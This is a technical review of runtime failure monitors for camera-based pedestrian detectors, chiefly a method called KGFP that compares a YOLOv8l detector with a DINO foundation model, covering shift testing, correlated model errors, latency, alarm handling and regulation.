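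Sketches and tattoos of people are a poor substitute for fog or night when testing a monitor, because the detector fails for a different reason. The person in a line drawing is usually complete and easy for a human to recognise, but the detector misses them because it was trained on photographs. At night or in fog, the image lacks much of the information needed to recognise a person. A pedestrian in dark clothing may differ from the background by only a few brightness levels, so DINO also has little information to use. Success on sketches could therefore overstate how well a monitor will work after dark. Poor results on tattoos matter little for a monitor used in a car.

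Results on drawings are even less useful for predicting performance with a new camera. A camera change affects every frame in the same way, often invisibly, and may shift all scores by a similar amount. COCO-O's images come from many cameras, scanners and drawing programs, so each domain mixes such shifts together. The weather photographs have this problem too. They are also pictures that somebody chose to publish, whereas an automatic camera also records frames with drops on the lens or headlights shining straight into it.

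### Three monitors on damaged runway images

The runway-detection experiment by Dario and colleagues tests shifts closer to those a camera might encounter. It uses a small YOLOv5 detector on synthetic landing images from Google Earth. Dario and colleagues split the images by runway because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would leak information. The detector was trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways, validated on 5 other runways and tested on 79 more. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew a false box or placed its box with an IoU below 0.7.

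The monitor for operating conditions uses the aircraft's position, and the monitor for unfamiliar input uses simple image properties such as brightness. The monitor for model errors checks the detector's internal values for each predicted box and raises an alarm if they fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images in five ways (brightening, two kinds of blur, fog and noise), each at three strengths. The damage doesn't affect the position data, so they left out the monitor of operating conditions. They report each result as a share of all images. Dividing by the number of unsafe or safe images shows better whether a monitor can tell the two apart:

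| Test images | Detector errors | Unfamiliar input: unsafe / safe images flagged | Model errors: unsafe / safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Strong brightening | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

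The monitor of unfamiliar input usually detects severe damage but doesn't reliably predict which images the detector will get wrong. On undamaged images, its predictions are about as good as chance. With strong noise or brightening, it catches every error because it rejects every image. Dario and colleagues consider such rejections acceptable because these conditions are rare. This is reasonable for strong noise, where the detector is wrong four times out of five. But in dense fog, the monitor rejects nearly all images even though the detector is still right on 71% of them.

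The monitor of model errors is more selective in fog, where it flags unsafe images about twice as often as safe ones. With strong noise it does worse than chance, flagging 46% of the safe images but only 6% of the unsafe ones. Dario and colleagues think the monitor does poorly on damaged images because it is closely tied to the detector, so whatever disturbs the detector also disturbs the monitor. A simpler reason is probably that the monitor checks predicted boxes, so if noise leaves the detector with no boxes, the monitor has nothing to check and raises no alarm. KGFP doesn't have this gap because it reads the feature maps of the whole image.

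Dario and colleagues recommend checking for unfamiliar input first, then checking the remaining inputs for model errors. With medium frosted blur, however, the two checks together caught only 29% of the errors. The image damage was also simulated. The original test set included real landing footage, but they left it out because the detector had been trained only on synthetic images. They therefore did not test the shift from synthetic to real images, which would have been the most informative one.

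### A better test of shift

A test for a monitor like KGFP should hold out whole sites, as the runway experiment did, and preferably many of them, because performance can vary widely between sites. In *One-Shot Badminton Shuttle Detection for Mobile Robots* (2026), the detector's recall ranged from 14% to 89% across five runs, each with a different location left out of training, so a test at a single new site could have produced either figure.

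Tests should also change one condition at a time. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in Japan, separates changes of region, camera placement, image type and lighting within one dataset. A car could carry two different cameras side by side, recording the same streets. Any difference between the detector's scores on the two cameras' images from the same moment would then come almost entirely from the camera. The same people should annotate all the images under the same rules because, as *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out, a detector can also appear to get worse when two datasets name or divide their classes differently.

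The test material should be continuous video, because separate photographs don't show how long an alarm lasts or whether it comes before a car reaches a pedestrian. It should include natural bad weather, which Becker and colleagues found harder to recognise than simulated damage. Results should be reported separately for each condition, because an average would not show that a monitor works in rain but fails at night. *RT-SDGOD* (2026) gives separate results for driving detectors on clear nights, rainy nights, rainy dusk and foggy days.

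The first run should use the frozen threshold from the familiar images. For each condition, the evaluators should report the detector's recall without a gate, recall among accepted images, coverage, the false-alarm rate, the share of failures caught and the AUROC. They can then recalibrate the threshold on a small labelled sample from the new condition and measure again on other drives. Comparing the two runs shows what has gone wrong, as in these invented results:

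| Condition | AUROC | Frozen threshold: false alarms / failures caught | Recalibrated: false alarms / failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar site by day | 0.93 | 5% / 67% | not needed |
| New camera by day | 0.92 | 31% / 93% | 5% / 63% |
| Familiar site at night | 0.65 | 4% / 11% | 5% / 14% |

With the new camera, only the threshold is wrong, and recalibrating it nearly restores the original performance. At night the false-alarm rate looks fine, but the monitor catches few failures at either threshold. The monitor needs retraining with night images, or the system should treat night driving as outside its operating conditions. A test that reported only false alarms would have identified the new camera as the problem instead of night driving.

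*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests recalibration on a monitor that detects deliberately manipulated images. The monitor's threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Slight changes in brightness and contrast hardly affected this rate, but severe pixelation and noise raised it. Setting a new threshold for each type of change, using images with that change, brought all five measured rates back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. The share of manipulated images caught has to be measured separately.

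The calibration sample needs labels. Worse scores at a new site could mean that the images merely look different or that the detector is missing more people, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) makes the same point about harmless drift and true anomalies in unlabelled data. The sample can be fairly small: with 200 safe images from separate scenes and a target of 5%, the actual false-alarm rate would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of the target. Two hundred consecutive video frames would be much less reliable for calibration. If the detector misses someone in most frames at a site, even 200 safe images may be hard to find, and the detector then needs retraining before its monitor does.

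## How independent the second model is

Fog and darkness are dangerous for KGFP partly because they can affect both of its large models at once. When a single cause makes two parts fail together, such as a blown fuse silencing two smoke alarms, safety engineers call it a common-cause failure. Two parts are independent in this sense if no such cause exists. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, lets engineers count the safety benefit of a redundant part only if it shares no failure modes with the other part. They have to verify this or include the dependence in their statistics.

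Independence means that when the detector misses a person and the check raises no alarm, the two failures should have separate causes. The alarms themselves should still be related to the misses, because a check that raised alarms at random in 5% of frames would catch only 5% of the misses.

### The cost of a shared cause

The rate of misses without an alarm is

P(unflagged miss) = P(miss) × P(no alarm | miss)

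where the last term is the share of misses on which the check stays silent. Suppose the detector misses somebody in 200 of 10,000 frames. If the check stays silent on 10% of these misses, 20 frames contain an unflagged miss, or 0.2%.

Now suppose that 89 of the 200 misses happen in the dark, where the foundation model can't detect the person either, so the check flags none of them. It still flags 90% of the other 111, leaving 11 unflagged. That makes 89 + 11 = 100 unflagged misses, which is half of all misses and a rate of 1%. An engineer who had tested the check only by day and multiplied 2% by 10% would have estimated 0.2%, a fifth of the actual rate.

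The formula doesn't assume independence. If engineers measure P(no alarm | miss) on misses like those in operation, the result already accounts for every cause that makes both models fail. For KGFP on COCO, it is probably about 33%, based on a rough estimate that KGFP catches two thirds of the unsafe images. Measuring it on 500 unsafe images would give a standard error of about 2 percentage points. However, COCO may be the wrong dataset for this measurement, since Miller and colleagues found that detectors miss objects for different reasons in robotics than on benchmarks.

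Very low failure rates are much harder to establish. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, consider two networks that do the same task and each fail with probability p. If ρ is the correlation between their errors,

P(both fail) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

If each model fails on 1% of images and their errors are independent, both fail on 1 image in 10,000. A correlation of only 0.01 between their errors doubles this rate, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 50 in 10,000. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate how much data it takes to prove that the correlation is low enough. For a tolerated rate of one joint failure in a million images, it takes roughly 3 to 14 million labelled images, about as many as a direct test of the combined system would need.

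### How often vision models fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of two small image classifiers. When both networks were trained on the same images, it was 0.71 on handwritten letters and about 0.74 on CIFAR-10. With separate training images, different architectures and different starting weights, it was still 0.58 on the letters and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Each of these more diverse networks misclassified about 10% of the letters, so a correlation of 0.58 implies that when one was wrong, the other was also wrong 62% of the time.

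They then trained networks to make different errors. Pushing the correlation below 0.3 cut average accuracy on letters from 91% to about 72%. A milder version of this training raised the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point.

Larger networks seem to share fewer errors than these small ones. A common measure is error consistency, which *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) defines as

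κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on an input when both are right or both are wrong. κ compares how often they agree with how often they would if their errors were independent, so independent errors give a κ of 0. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports an average κ of 0.23 between different deep networks. If two networks are each right 80% of the time, a κ of 0.23 means that the second is wrong on 38% of the first one's errors, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

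The second model's independence seems to depend more on its training data than on its architecture. In Gottschalk and colleagues' tests, separate training images lowered the correlation, but a different architecture made almost no difference. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) similarly found that two different architectures trained on ImageNet shared more errors than two copies of one architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a restyled version of it.

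Even models from competing companies can fail on the same images. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from the object in each of 452 photographs, such as the handlebar of a bicycle, and asked nine vision-language models whether the part was visible. All nine were wrong on 73 of the images. If their errors were independent, their individual error rates of 30% to 60% would produce less than one such image. Human annotators answered correctly 98% of the time, so the images contained enough information. The models probably learned similar patterns of what a bicycle looks like. They reported something that wasn't there, which is the reverse of missing a pedestrian, but similar learned patterns could also make two models miss a person who looks unusual.

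Better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models agreed more often when both were wrong. The related Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text.

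*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two models agree on which images are similar. For each of 1,024 images, it found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many the models had in common. The overlap was 54% for the best-matching layers of two vision models and 14% for a vision model and a language model that received the captions, compared with about 1% by chance. The vision models were all self-supervised (DINOv2, DINOv3 and one other), so a detector may resemble DINO less than these models resemble each other.

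Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent convergence between networks comes from the measurement, because wider and deeper networks score higher by chance. After they corrected for this, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. The networks' representations are therefore increasingly similar in which items they place close together, but there is much less evidence that they match as a whole.

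Comparing two models' representations is not enough to prove whether they share errors. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) found that image classifiers with many features in common tended to share many errors, but that some pairs with few features in common also shared many errors.

Partial independence still helps. When five separately trained networks classified the letters, at least one was right on 96% of the images, compared with 91% for a typical single network. All five were therefore wrong on only 4% of the images, less than half the typical network's 9% error rate. The gain was larger when each network received a different view of a three-dimensional digit. The correlation fell to 0.24, and at least one network was right on 97% of the digits, although the single networks reached only 70% to 82%. A pedestrian detector could similarly accept any person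 that at least one network finds, but Gottschalk and colleagues warn that this would also add false detections.

KGFP's two large models differ in task, training method and data, so they may share fewer errors than two classifiers do. Nobody has published a measurement of their shared errors.

### What KGFP's two models share

YOLOv8l and DINO process the same camera frame, so motion blur, darkness, glare and dirt on the lens affect both, and a second model can't recover what the camera didn't record. An attacker could also try to alter an image so that it misleads both models, a risk that Zimmermann and colleagues mention but did not test.

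The training photographs may be similar too. YOLOv8l was trained on COCO and DINO on ImageNet, and both consist largely of photographs people chose to take and put online. These probably include few pedestrians seen through a wet windscreen at night. All of KGFP's failure labels also come from COCO, so the small networks that compare the two models may have learned little about such scenes.

KGFP uses cross-attention to feed the DINO embedding into the detector's branch, so a distortion in the embedding reaches both of the vectors that KGFP compares and could move them in the same direction. Cross-attention adds little recall, so a designer who needs to argue that the second model is independent should probably leave it out.

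Zimmermann and colleagues nevertheless state that the two embeddings diverge when either model operates outside its area of competence, and that this "reliably flags unsafe images". For this to be true, the failing model's vector would have to move, the other model's vector would have to stay where it was or move differently, and the angle between them would have to grow past the threshold, even if the model failed on only one small figure in an otherwise normal frame.

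The reported results don't support the word "reliably". KGFP separates safe from unsafe images less well on the unfamiliar images of COCO-O than on COCO, and it still accepts many COCO-O images in which the detector misses people. The claim also conflicts with the paper's other claim that KGFP doesn't flag harmless novelty. If an image is unfamiliar to DINO but the detector finds everyone in it, a widening angle produces a false alarm.

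COCO-O can't test the mechanism itself, because both models receive the same strange picture. A better experiment would darken or blur the image for one model at a time:

| Image for YOLOv8l | Image for DINO | What the claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | small angle if the detector finds everyone |
| degraded | clean | large angle once the detector starts missing people |
| clean | degraded | large angle, although the detector works normally |
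| degraded | degraded | large angle |

The last row shows the effect of a dirty lens. If the angle grew in the two middle rows but shrank again in the last one, KGFP would have a common-cause failure in the case that matters.

### Disagreement or scene difficulty

KGFP could also score well without detecting disagreement about any particular person. Crowded images are more likely to be unsafe, so it may partly be estimating how many people are in the picture.

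Suppose half of the images show one person and half show seven, which averages four, as in COCO. Suppose also that the detector misses each person independently with a probability of 35.7%, its miss rate on COCO. Then 36% of the images with one person are unsafe, and 95% of those with seven. A monitor that only counted people would have an AUROC of 0.83 (counting ties as half), without any information about whom the detector had missed. KGFP's AUROC is 0.929. Real crowds also contain more small and half-hidden people, which would make counting even more effective.

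A classifier trained on DINO embeddings alone did far worse than KGFP, even though it should be able to tell a crowd from a single person. This is evidence against the explanation that KGFP estimates crowding. But the detector's features are much better for counting people than one vector for the whole image, so KGFP may still be estimating crowding mainly from YOLOv8l's features.

Evidence also suggests that disagreement between models depends largely on the image. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much CLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained on labels agreed about each image's nearest neighbours. They then trained a small network to predict this agreement from just one of the three models' embeddings. The predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.71 to 0.75, so one embedding accounted for about half of the variation in agreement.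 If this carries over to KGFP, YOLOv8l alone might provide much of the information that comes from comparing it with DINO.

Three controls would help to separate the two explanations:

| Control | Result that would support disagreement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict failures from the number and size of people | much worse than KGFP | nearly as good as KGFP |
| Shuffle DINO embeddings among images with similar crowds | KGFP gets much worse | little change |
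| Replace DINO with a fixed vector and retrain | KGFP gets much worse | little change |

The first control needs two versions, one using the annotated people, which gives an upper limit, and one using the detector's own boxes, which would also work on the road. Zimmermann and colleagues cite earlier research that found size and occlusion to be the main factors in detector failures, so the list should include occlusion wherever annotations exist.

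Shuffling is a standard way to test whether a pairing matters. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of items between two models to measure how much similarity arises by chance. For KGFP, a completely random shuffle would be too crude because it would pair very different scenes, such as a street and a kitchen. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, shuffled only within classes. They scored photographs by how well classifiers coped with artificially damaged copies, then used the scores to predict which photographs would fail after someone rephotographed them from a screen or a print. The predictions got worse when they reassigned the scores among photographs of the same class, so the scores contained information about individual images. The equivalent for KGFP would be to exchange embeddings only between images with similar numbers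 and sizes of people. The test should also include a version of KGFP retrained on shuffled pairs, since the original might do badly only because such pairs are new to it.

The only control Zimmermann and colleagues ran was swapping one foundation model for another, and the four models gave nearly the same results. This fits both explanations, because any good vision model might register the missed person and can also tell a busy scene from an empty one. Replacing the foundation model with a fixed vector or an untrained network would be more informative.

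None of these controls shows directly whether a single small figure affects the embedding. Researchers could test this by erasing the pedestrian between the vans with an image editor and measuring how much the DINO embedding and KGFP's cosine change. They would also have to erase a patch of road of the same size for comparison, because editing leaves traces. Luo and colleagues found that one model's internal values separated edited from original photographs quite well, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, but they couldn't tell whether those values reflected the missing part or the editing.

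A monitor that measures scene difficulty would still be useful, since a car should slow down near a crowd that its detector handles badly. But it would probably raise no alarm when the detector makes an uncommon mistake in a scene that looks easy, such as a quiet street with a lone pedestrian.

### A second detector or another sensor

A second detector returns a box, so the system can locate the missed person. However, it can miss the same people as the first detector for the same reasons. Schwaiger and colleagues' second person detector caught far fewer of the first one's misses than their body-part detector did, so a second detector should differ from the first in its task and preferably in its training data too.

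Open-vocabulary detectors, which search for the objects named in a text query, are obvious candidates for the second model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, tested four of them on photographs of people in forests. Without training on such images, the detectors reached an average recall of 66% to 74% for people. This figure includes boxes of any confidence but is based on closer overlap than the usual IoU of 0.5, so it isn't comparable with YOLOv8l's recall on COCO. For three of the detectors, the results for "person" depended on what else the query named. One had an average precision of 48.6% for "person" alone and 58.7% when the query also included "gloves". The fourth, OWLv2, was practically unaffected. Kim and colleagues didn't examine how often these detectors miss the same people as an ordinary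 detector, which a monitor's designer would need to know.

In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues use a small separate classifier to check each box that the detector returns, so it can expose false boxes but not missed people. In artificial fog, the classifier's accuracy on people fell from 89.3% to 34.6%. Adding a filter that removes most of the effect of colour and lighting raised it to 84.7%. Designers can therefore protect a check against a known cause of failure that it shares with the detector, at least when the image still contains the person's outline.

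Adding a different type of sensor removes some causes of failure that a second model can't. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as largely immune to poor light and highly resistant to bad weather. A radar could therefore detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. But it provides much less information than a camera about what an object is, and reflections can make it detect objects that don't exist. Lidar measures shape precisely and supplies its own light, but fog and rain scatter its beam.

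Different sensors can also fail from a shared cause. Possenti and colleagues list problems with calibration, software, hardware and weather, as well as combinations of faults. If the camera and radar clocks drift apart, for example, both sensors may work correctly while the software fails to match their results. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging a set of sensors by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. By that standard, radar would add more than DINO to a camera-based detector at night, but DINO would be more useful in daylight when the camera records a person clearly and the detector scores them as background.

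A second source must also be able to change the outcome. In Kidd and Spivey's night-time tests, some cars never slowed for a mannequin with reflective strips, and at least one of those cars had radar. When Luo and colleagues gave vision-language models a simulated detector report that a part was missing, 44% to 85% of the original errors remained.

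## Running the check in a working system

In a car or a factory, a monitor's alarm has to come early enough for the system to respond. If a car runs KGFP, its computer makes two resized copies of each camera frame, one for YOLOv8l and one for DINO. The detector returns its boxes, and its feature maps stay in memory until the DINO embedding is ready. KGFP's small networks then compute the cosine similarity. If it is below the threshold, the control software has to respond, for example by slowing the car.

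Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that running both large models adds significant overhead, but they give no timings. Published timings for similar networks allow a rough estimate.

### A time budget

NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin is a common computer in robots and vehicles. Jetson AI Lab's *Tutorial* lists YOLOv8l at 20, 42 and 73.5 images per second on three Jetson computers, using 16-bit numbers (FP16) for speed. The fastest is presumably the AGX Orin, which would take about 14 milliseconds per image. This is plausible, since Gomez Fernandez, Mendez-Rial and colleagues measured 10.6 milliseconds on an AGX Orin for a YOLOv8 of unstated size in *Benchmarking Edge Inference Strategies for Deep Learning Models in Industrial Machine Vision* (2026).

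The closest match for DINO is a depth-estimation network with an encoder of the same size. *Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?* (Jiang, 2026) reports a time of 26.8 milliseconds for that network. DINO should be faster in KGFP because Jiang's images were 50% larger and the network also had to produce a depth map.

| Step | Time on an AGX Orin |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8l | about 14 ms |
| DINO | up to about 27 ms |
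| KGFP's own networks | not measured, "negligible" according to Zimmermann and colleagues |
| Total | about 40 ms |

At 10 frames a second, the system has 100 milliseconds per frame, which is enough to run the two models one after the other. At 30 frames a second it has only 33 milliseconds, so the second model wouldn't finish before the next frame arrives. Keeping up is harder on smaller computers. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) reports that an encoder of DINO's size takes 19.9 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin Nano with images of only 224 by 224 pixels. KGFP's DINO input has more than five times as many pixels.

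The budget leaves out the camera, resizing and data transfer, which can take longer than the networks. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026), a monitor that flags unfamiliar objects first took 235 milliseconds per frame on the AGX Orin, even with a small DINOv2 encoder. Most of that time was spent on a scoring step that ran on the CPU instead of the GPU. Moving this step to the GPU cut the total to 62 milliseconds, and compiling the networks for the GPU raised the monitor's speed to 75 frames a second. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute KGFP's latency mainly to the two large models, but that holds only if the rest of the software is efficient.

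The car can brake for detected people as soon as YOLOv8l returns their boxes, without waiting for the check to finish, and respond to any alarm when it arrives. By this estimate, an alarm would come about 27 milliseconds after the boxes, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.4 metres.

### Ways to save time

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest running the check only on every Nth frame. If the detector first misses a pedestrian just after a checked frame, the next check comes N − 1 frames later. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and 10 frames a second, the extra delay is:

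| Frames checked | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance travelled in the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| every 2nd | 0.05 s | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| every 5th | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 5.6 m |
| every 10th | 0.45 s | 0.9 s | 12.5 m |

A car braking hard from 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 12 metres to stop. If the system checks only every tenth frame, the car can travel as far again while waiting for the next check. Checking every fifth frame at 30 frames a second is a better compromise, because the longest delay is 0.13 seconds, in which the car travels 1.9 metres. The average computing time per frame then falls from about 40 to 19 milliseconds. A checked frame still takes 40 milliseconds, so the check has to run in the background while the detector starts on the next frame.

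A smaller encoder makes the check itself faster. The small version of Jiang's depth network took 11.5 milliseconds, and the large one took 84.5. *DeFM* (2026) reports a similar gap between small and large encoders on the same computer. KGFP gained nothing from the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, so there is no reason to use them. A small encoder is worth trying, but Zimmermann and colleagues tested none smaller than DINO.

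They also suggest distillation, which means training a small network to reproduce a larger one's output. The small network would probably copy DINO least accurately in rare scenes, because it would see few of them in training, and the detector may also be more likely to miss a person in those scenes. The small network's designers should therefore compare how many misses KGFP catches with each network, as well as how similar the two networks' embeddings are on average.

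Dropping the second model and reading only the detector's own features saves the most computing time. *LFA* reports that its monitor adds less than a millisecond. But the check is then no longer independent of the detector, because a pedestrian that the detector's backbone fails to pick up is also missing from the features the check reads. However, nobody has shown how much DINO adds to KGFP, so the detector-only design is probably the first to test on a slow computer.

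The AGX Orin also has an accelerator separate from its graphics chip, so the two models could in principle run at the same time. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) describes a small detector that ran on this accelerator with 8-bit numbers and kept its accuracy. But YOLOv8l has about 60 times as many weights, and rounding to 8 bits would change the features that KGFP uses, even if the boxes stayed the same.

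### What an alarm can trigger

Ferreira and colleagues point out that most studies of monitors don't cover what the system should do after an alarm. The usual proposal is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't rely on the faulty component. Such a controller is hard to build for a car when only a neural network can find the pedestrians, so in practice the fallback is often a human driver or an emergency brake. Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing over to the driver is dangerous when there is little time to react, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

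The right response depends on the setting:

| Setting | Possible response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Car in town | slow down and prepare the brakes | frequent slowing annoys passengers and following traffic |
| Car on a motorway | increase the gap and ask the driver to take over | the driver may respond too late |
| Industrial robot | stop until someone has checked the area | lost production |
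| Delivery robot | stop and call a remote operator | it may block the pavement |
| Surveillance camera | show the frame to an operator | the operator may stop looking |

A mild response, such as slowing down, is often better than a stop because a false alarm then causes little disruption. Slowing a vehicle from 50 to 30 km/h shortens its braking distance from about 12 metres to 4. An industrial robot can usually stop safely, but frequent stops reduce its working time. If a false alarm came every 40 seconds of operation and each restart took 30 seconds, the robot would stand still for over 40% of the time.

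KGFP's alarm applies to the whole image, which limits how the car can respond. When the detector misses a person, the alarm doesn't show where the person is, so the car can't steer around them or determine whether they are in its lane or behind a fence. It also can't point a sharper camera at the right spot, which is one of the remedies that Ferreira and colleagues describe.

After an alarm, the software could retrieve the person boxes that the detector had discarded for low confidence and treat them as possible pedestrians, without running the detector again. Many of these boxes would be wrong, but the car would use them only while the alarm lasted. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test this, and it seems an obvious next experiment.

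Another sensor can supply a position. During an alarm, the car could brake for objects that only the radar detects, which it might normally ignore as reflections. A second camera is cheaper. In Jiang's tests, a stereo network computed a depth map from two cameras in 8.6 milliseconds, a third of the time allowed for DINO above. The depth map would give the position and distance of an upright object in the lane that has no bounding box. However, Jiang tested only indoor scenes with depths of up to 7.6 metres, and darkness affects both cameras.

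### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue a key challenge and say that KGFP significantly reduces false alarms by ignoring harmless novelty. Their experiments don't show this reduction, because the researchers set the monitors to the same false-alarm rate on familiar images and didn't report the rates on unfamiliar ones. The experiments also didn't involve operators.

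Operators have good reason to stop checking alarms if most are false, which can happen even when the false-alarm rate looks low. If 1% of frames are unsafe, only about one alarm in nine is correct at the settings used earlier. KGFP may make this worse because it doesn't mark the missed person in the frame. An operator who glances at the frame may also overlook a small, half-hidden pedestrian and count a correct alarm as false.

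Designers can reduce operators' workload by combining successive flagged frames into one alarm and showing the discarded boxes as places to look. They should test the system with operators over whole shifts, inserting recorded frames with known misses and measuring how often and how quickly operators find the missed person. A short trial with alert volunteers would probably give too favourable a result.

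### Keeping the check valid

KGFP is trained to predict one detector's misses from the features of two particular models, so updating any of these models can invalidate it.

| Change | Work required |
|---|---|
| New detector weights | label the new misses, retrain KGFP, reset the threshold |
| New foundation model | retrain KGFP, reset the threshold |
| New camera or image processing | test on labelled images, reset the threshold, retrain if the ranking is worse |
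| New chip, number format or runtime software | compare scores on stored images, reset the threshold if they have shifted |

Recompiling a model is an easy change to overlook because the weights stay the same. Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv8, tells users to rebuild the compiled model for the chip and software version they use, but compiling can introduce serious errors. When de Martino and colleagues compiled DINOv2 in FP16 for the AGX Orin, the cosine similarity between its attention output and the original model's fell to almost zero. The same software worked correctly on a desktop graphics chip. Jiang had to work around compiler faults that affected two depth networks.

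For KGFP, such a fault could trigger an alarm on every frame, which somebody would soon notice. It could instead produce a nearly constant embedding and a cosine that stays above the threshold, so the check never raises an alarm. A simple precaution is to run a few stored images with known scores through the system at every start and not rely on the check if the scores have changed.

The system should log the score of every checked frame, the threshold, the software versions and the response to each alarm. According to Ferreira and colleagues, companies commonly store frames for later labelling and retraining, and frames flagged by a monitor are useful for both retraining and testing. But a log of alarms leaves out the detector's misses that the check failed to flag, so somebody also has to label a random sample of unflagged frames.

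Suppose a car records a million frames in 28 hours and the check flags 60,000. Annotators label 1,000 of the flagged frames and find a missed person in 100, so an estimated 6,000 flagged frames contain misses. They also label 2,000 of the 940,000 unflagged frames and find 10 misses, for an estimated 4,700 more. The check caught about 6,000 of 10,700 misses, or 56%. Because the unflagged sample contained only 10 misses, the true share could easily be 50% or 65%. The estimate is rough, but it describes the car's own roads, which a COCO result can't do. As with calibration, the frames should come from many separate scenes.

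Annotators can also use later frames to find earlier misses. If the detector finds a pedestrian at 20 metres, that person was probably already visible at 30, and a tracker running backwards through the recording can find the frames where the detector missed them. It won't find people the detector never detects, so the random sample is still necessary.

### Standards and law

*LFA* states that the EU AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, explicitly call for runtime monitoring, but cites no clause of either. This is a loose reading of the AI Act, which doesn't prescribe a failure monitor. The text published in 2024 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically (Article 12), to let the people overseeing them notice anomalies and stop the system (Article 14), and to be robust against errors, possibly through backup or fail-safe plans (Article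 15). A failure monitor could help meet these requirements.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for other high-risk systems to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The standalone systems' duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight did not change. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay mainly gave the EU more time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect.

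The EU AI Act leaves cars largely to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so a carmaker can't use the Act's articles as a checklist for a pedestrian detector. Industrial machines have their own EU regulation, under which a check that stops a robot when the detector may have missed a worker would probably count as a safety component. A failure of the check would then be a safety matter too.

### What image tests add to a safety argument

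A safety argument explains why a system is safe enough for a particular use and supports each claim with evidence. Zimmermann and colleagues cite IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and say that its highest level, SIL 4, requires runtime mechanisms as well as good test results. KGFP is far from that level. Even SIL 1, the lowest, requires a protective function that acts on demand to fail on fewer than one in ten demands, and by the rough estimate used earlier, KGFP raises no alarm on about a third of unsafe COCO images.

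Results on images also tend to look better than results in a complete system. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed. A dataset's scoring rules can also make results look better. On a benchmark of obstacles on roads, de Martino and colleagues set their monitor to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. It wrongly flagged 1.8% of normal pixels when they counted only the road area, as is usual, and 70.5% when they counted the whole image. A car that processes the whole image would get the higher rate unless it could reliably tell which pixels are road.

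A test like KGFP's can support the narrow claim that low scores on images of this kind often coincide with this detector missing people. That justifies a trial in vehicles, but not a claim that the check prevents a given share of accidents. The trial can start in shadow mode, in which the system logs alarms but doesn't act on them. Labelled samples from those drives would show the false-alarm rate, the share of misses caught and how early the alarms come. Until those measurements are available, engineers can let an alarm slow the car slightly, but they shouldn't accept a weaker detector or a higher speed because of the check.
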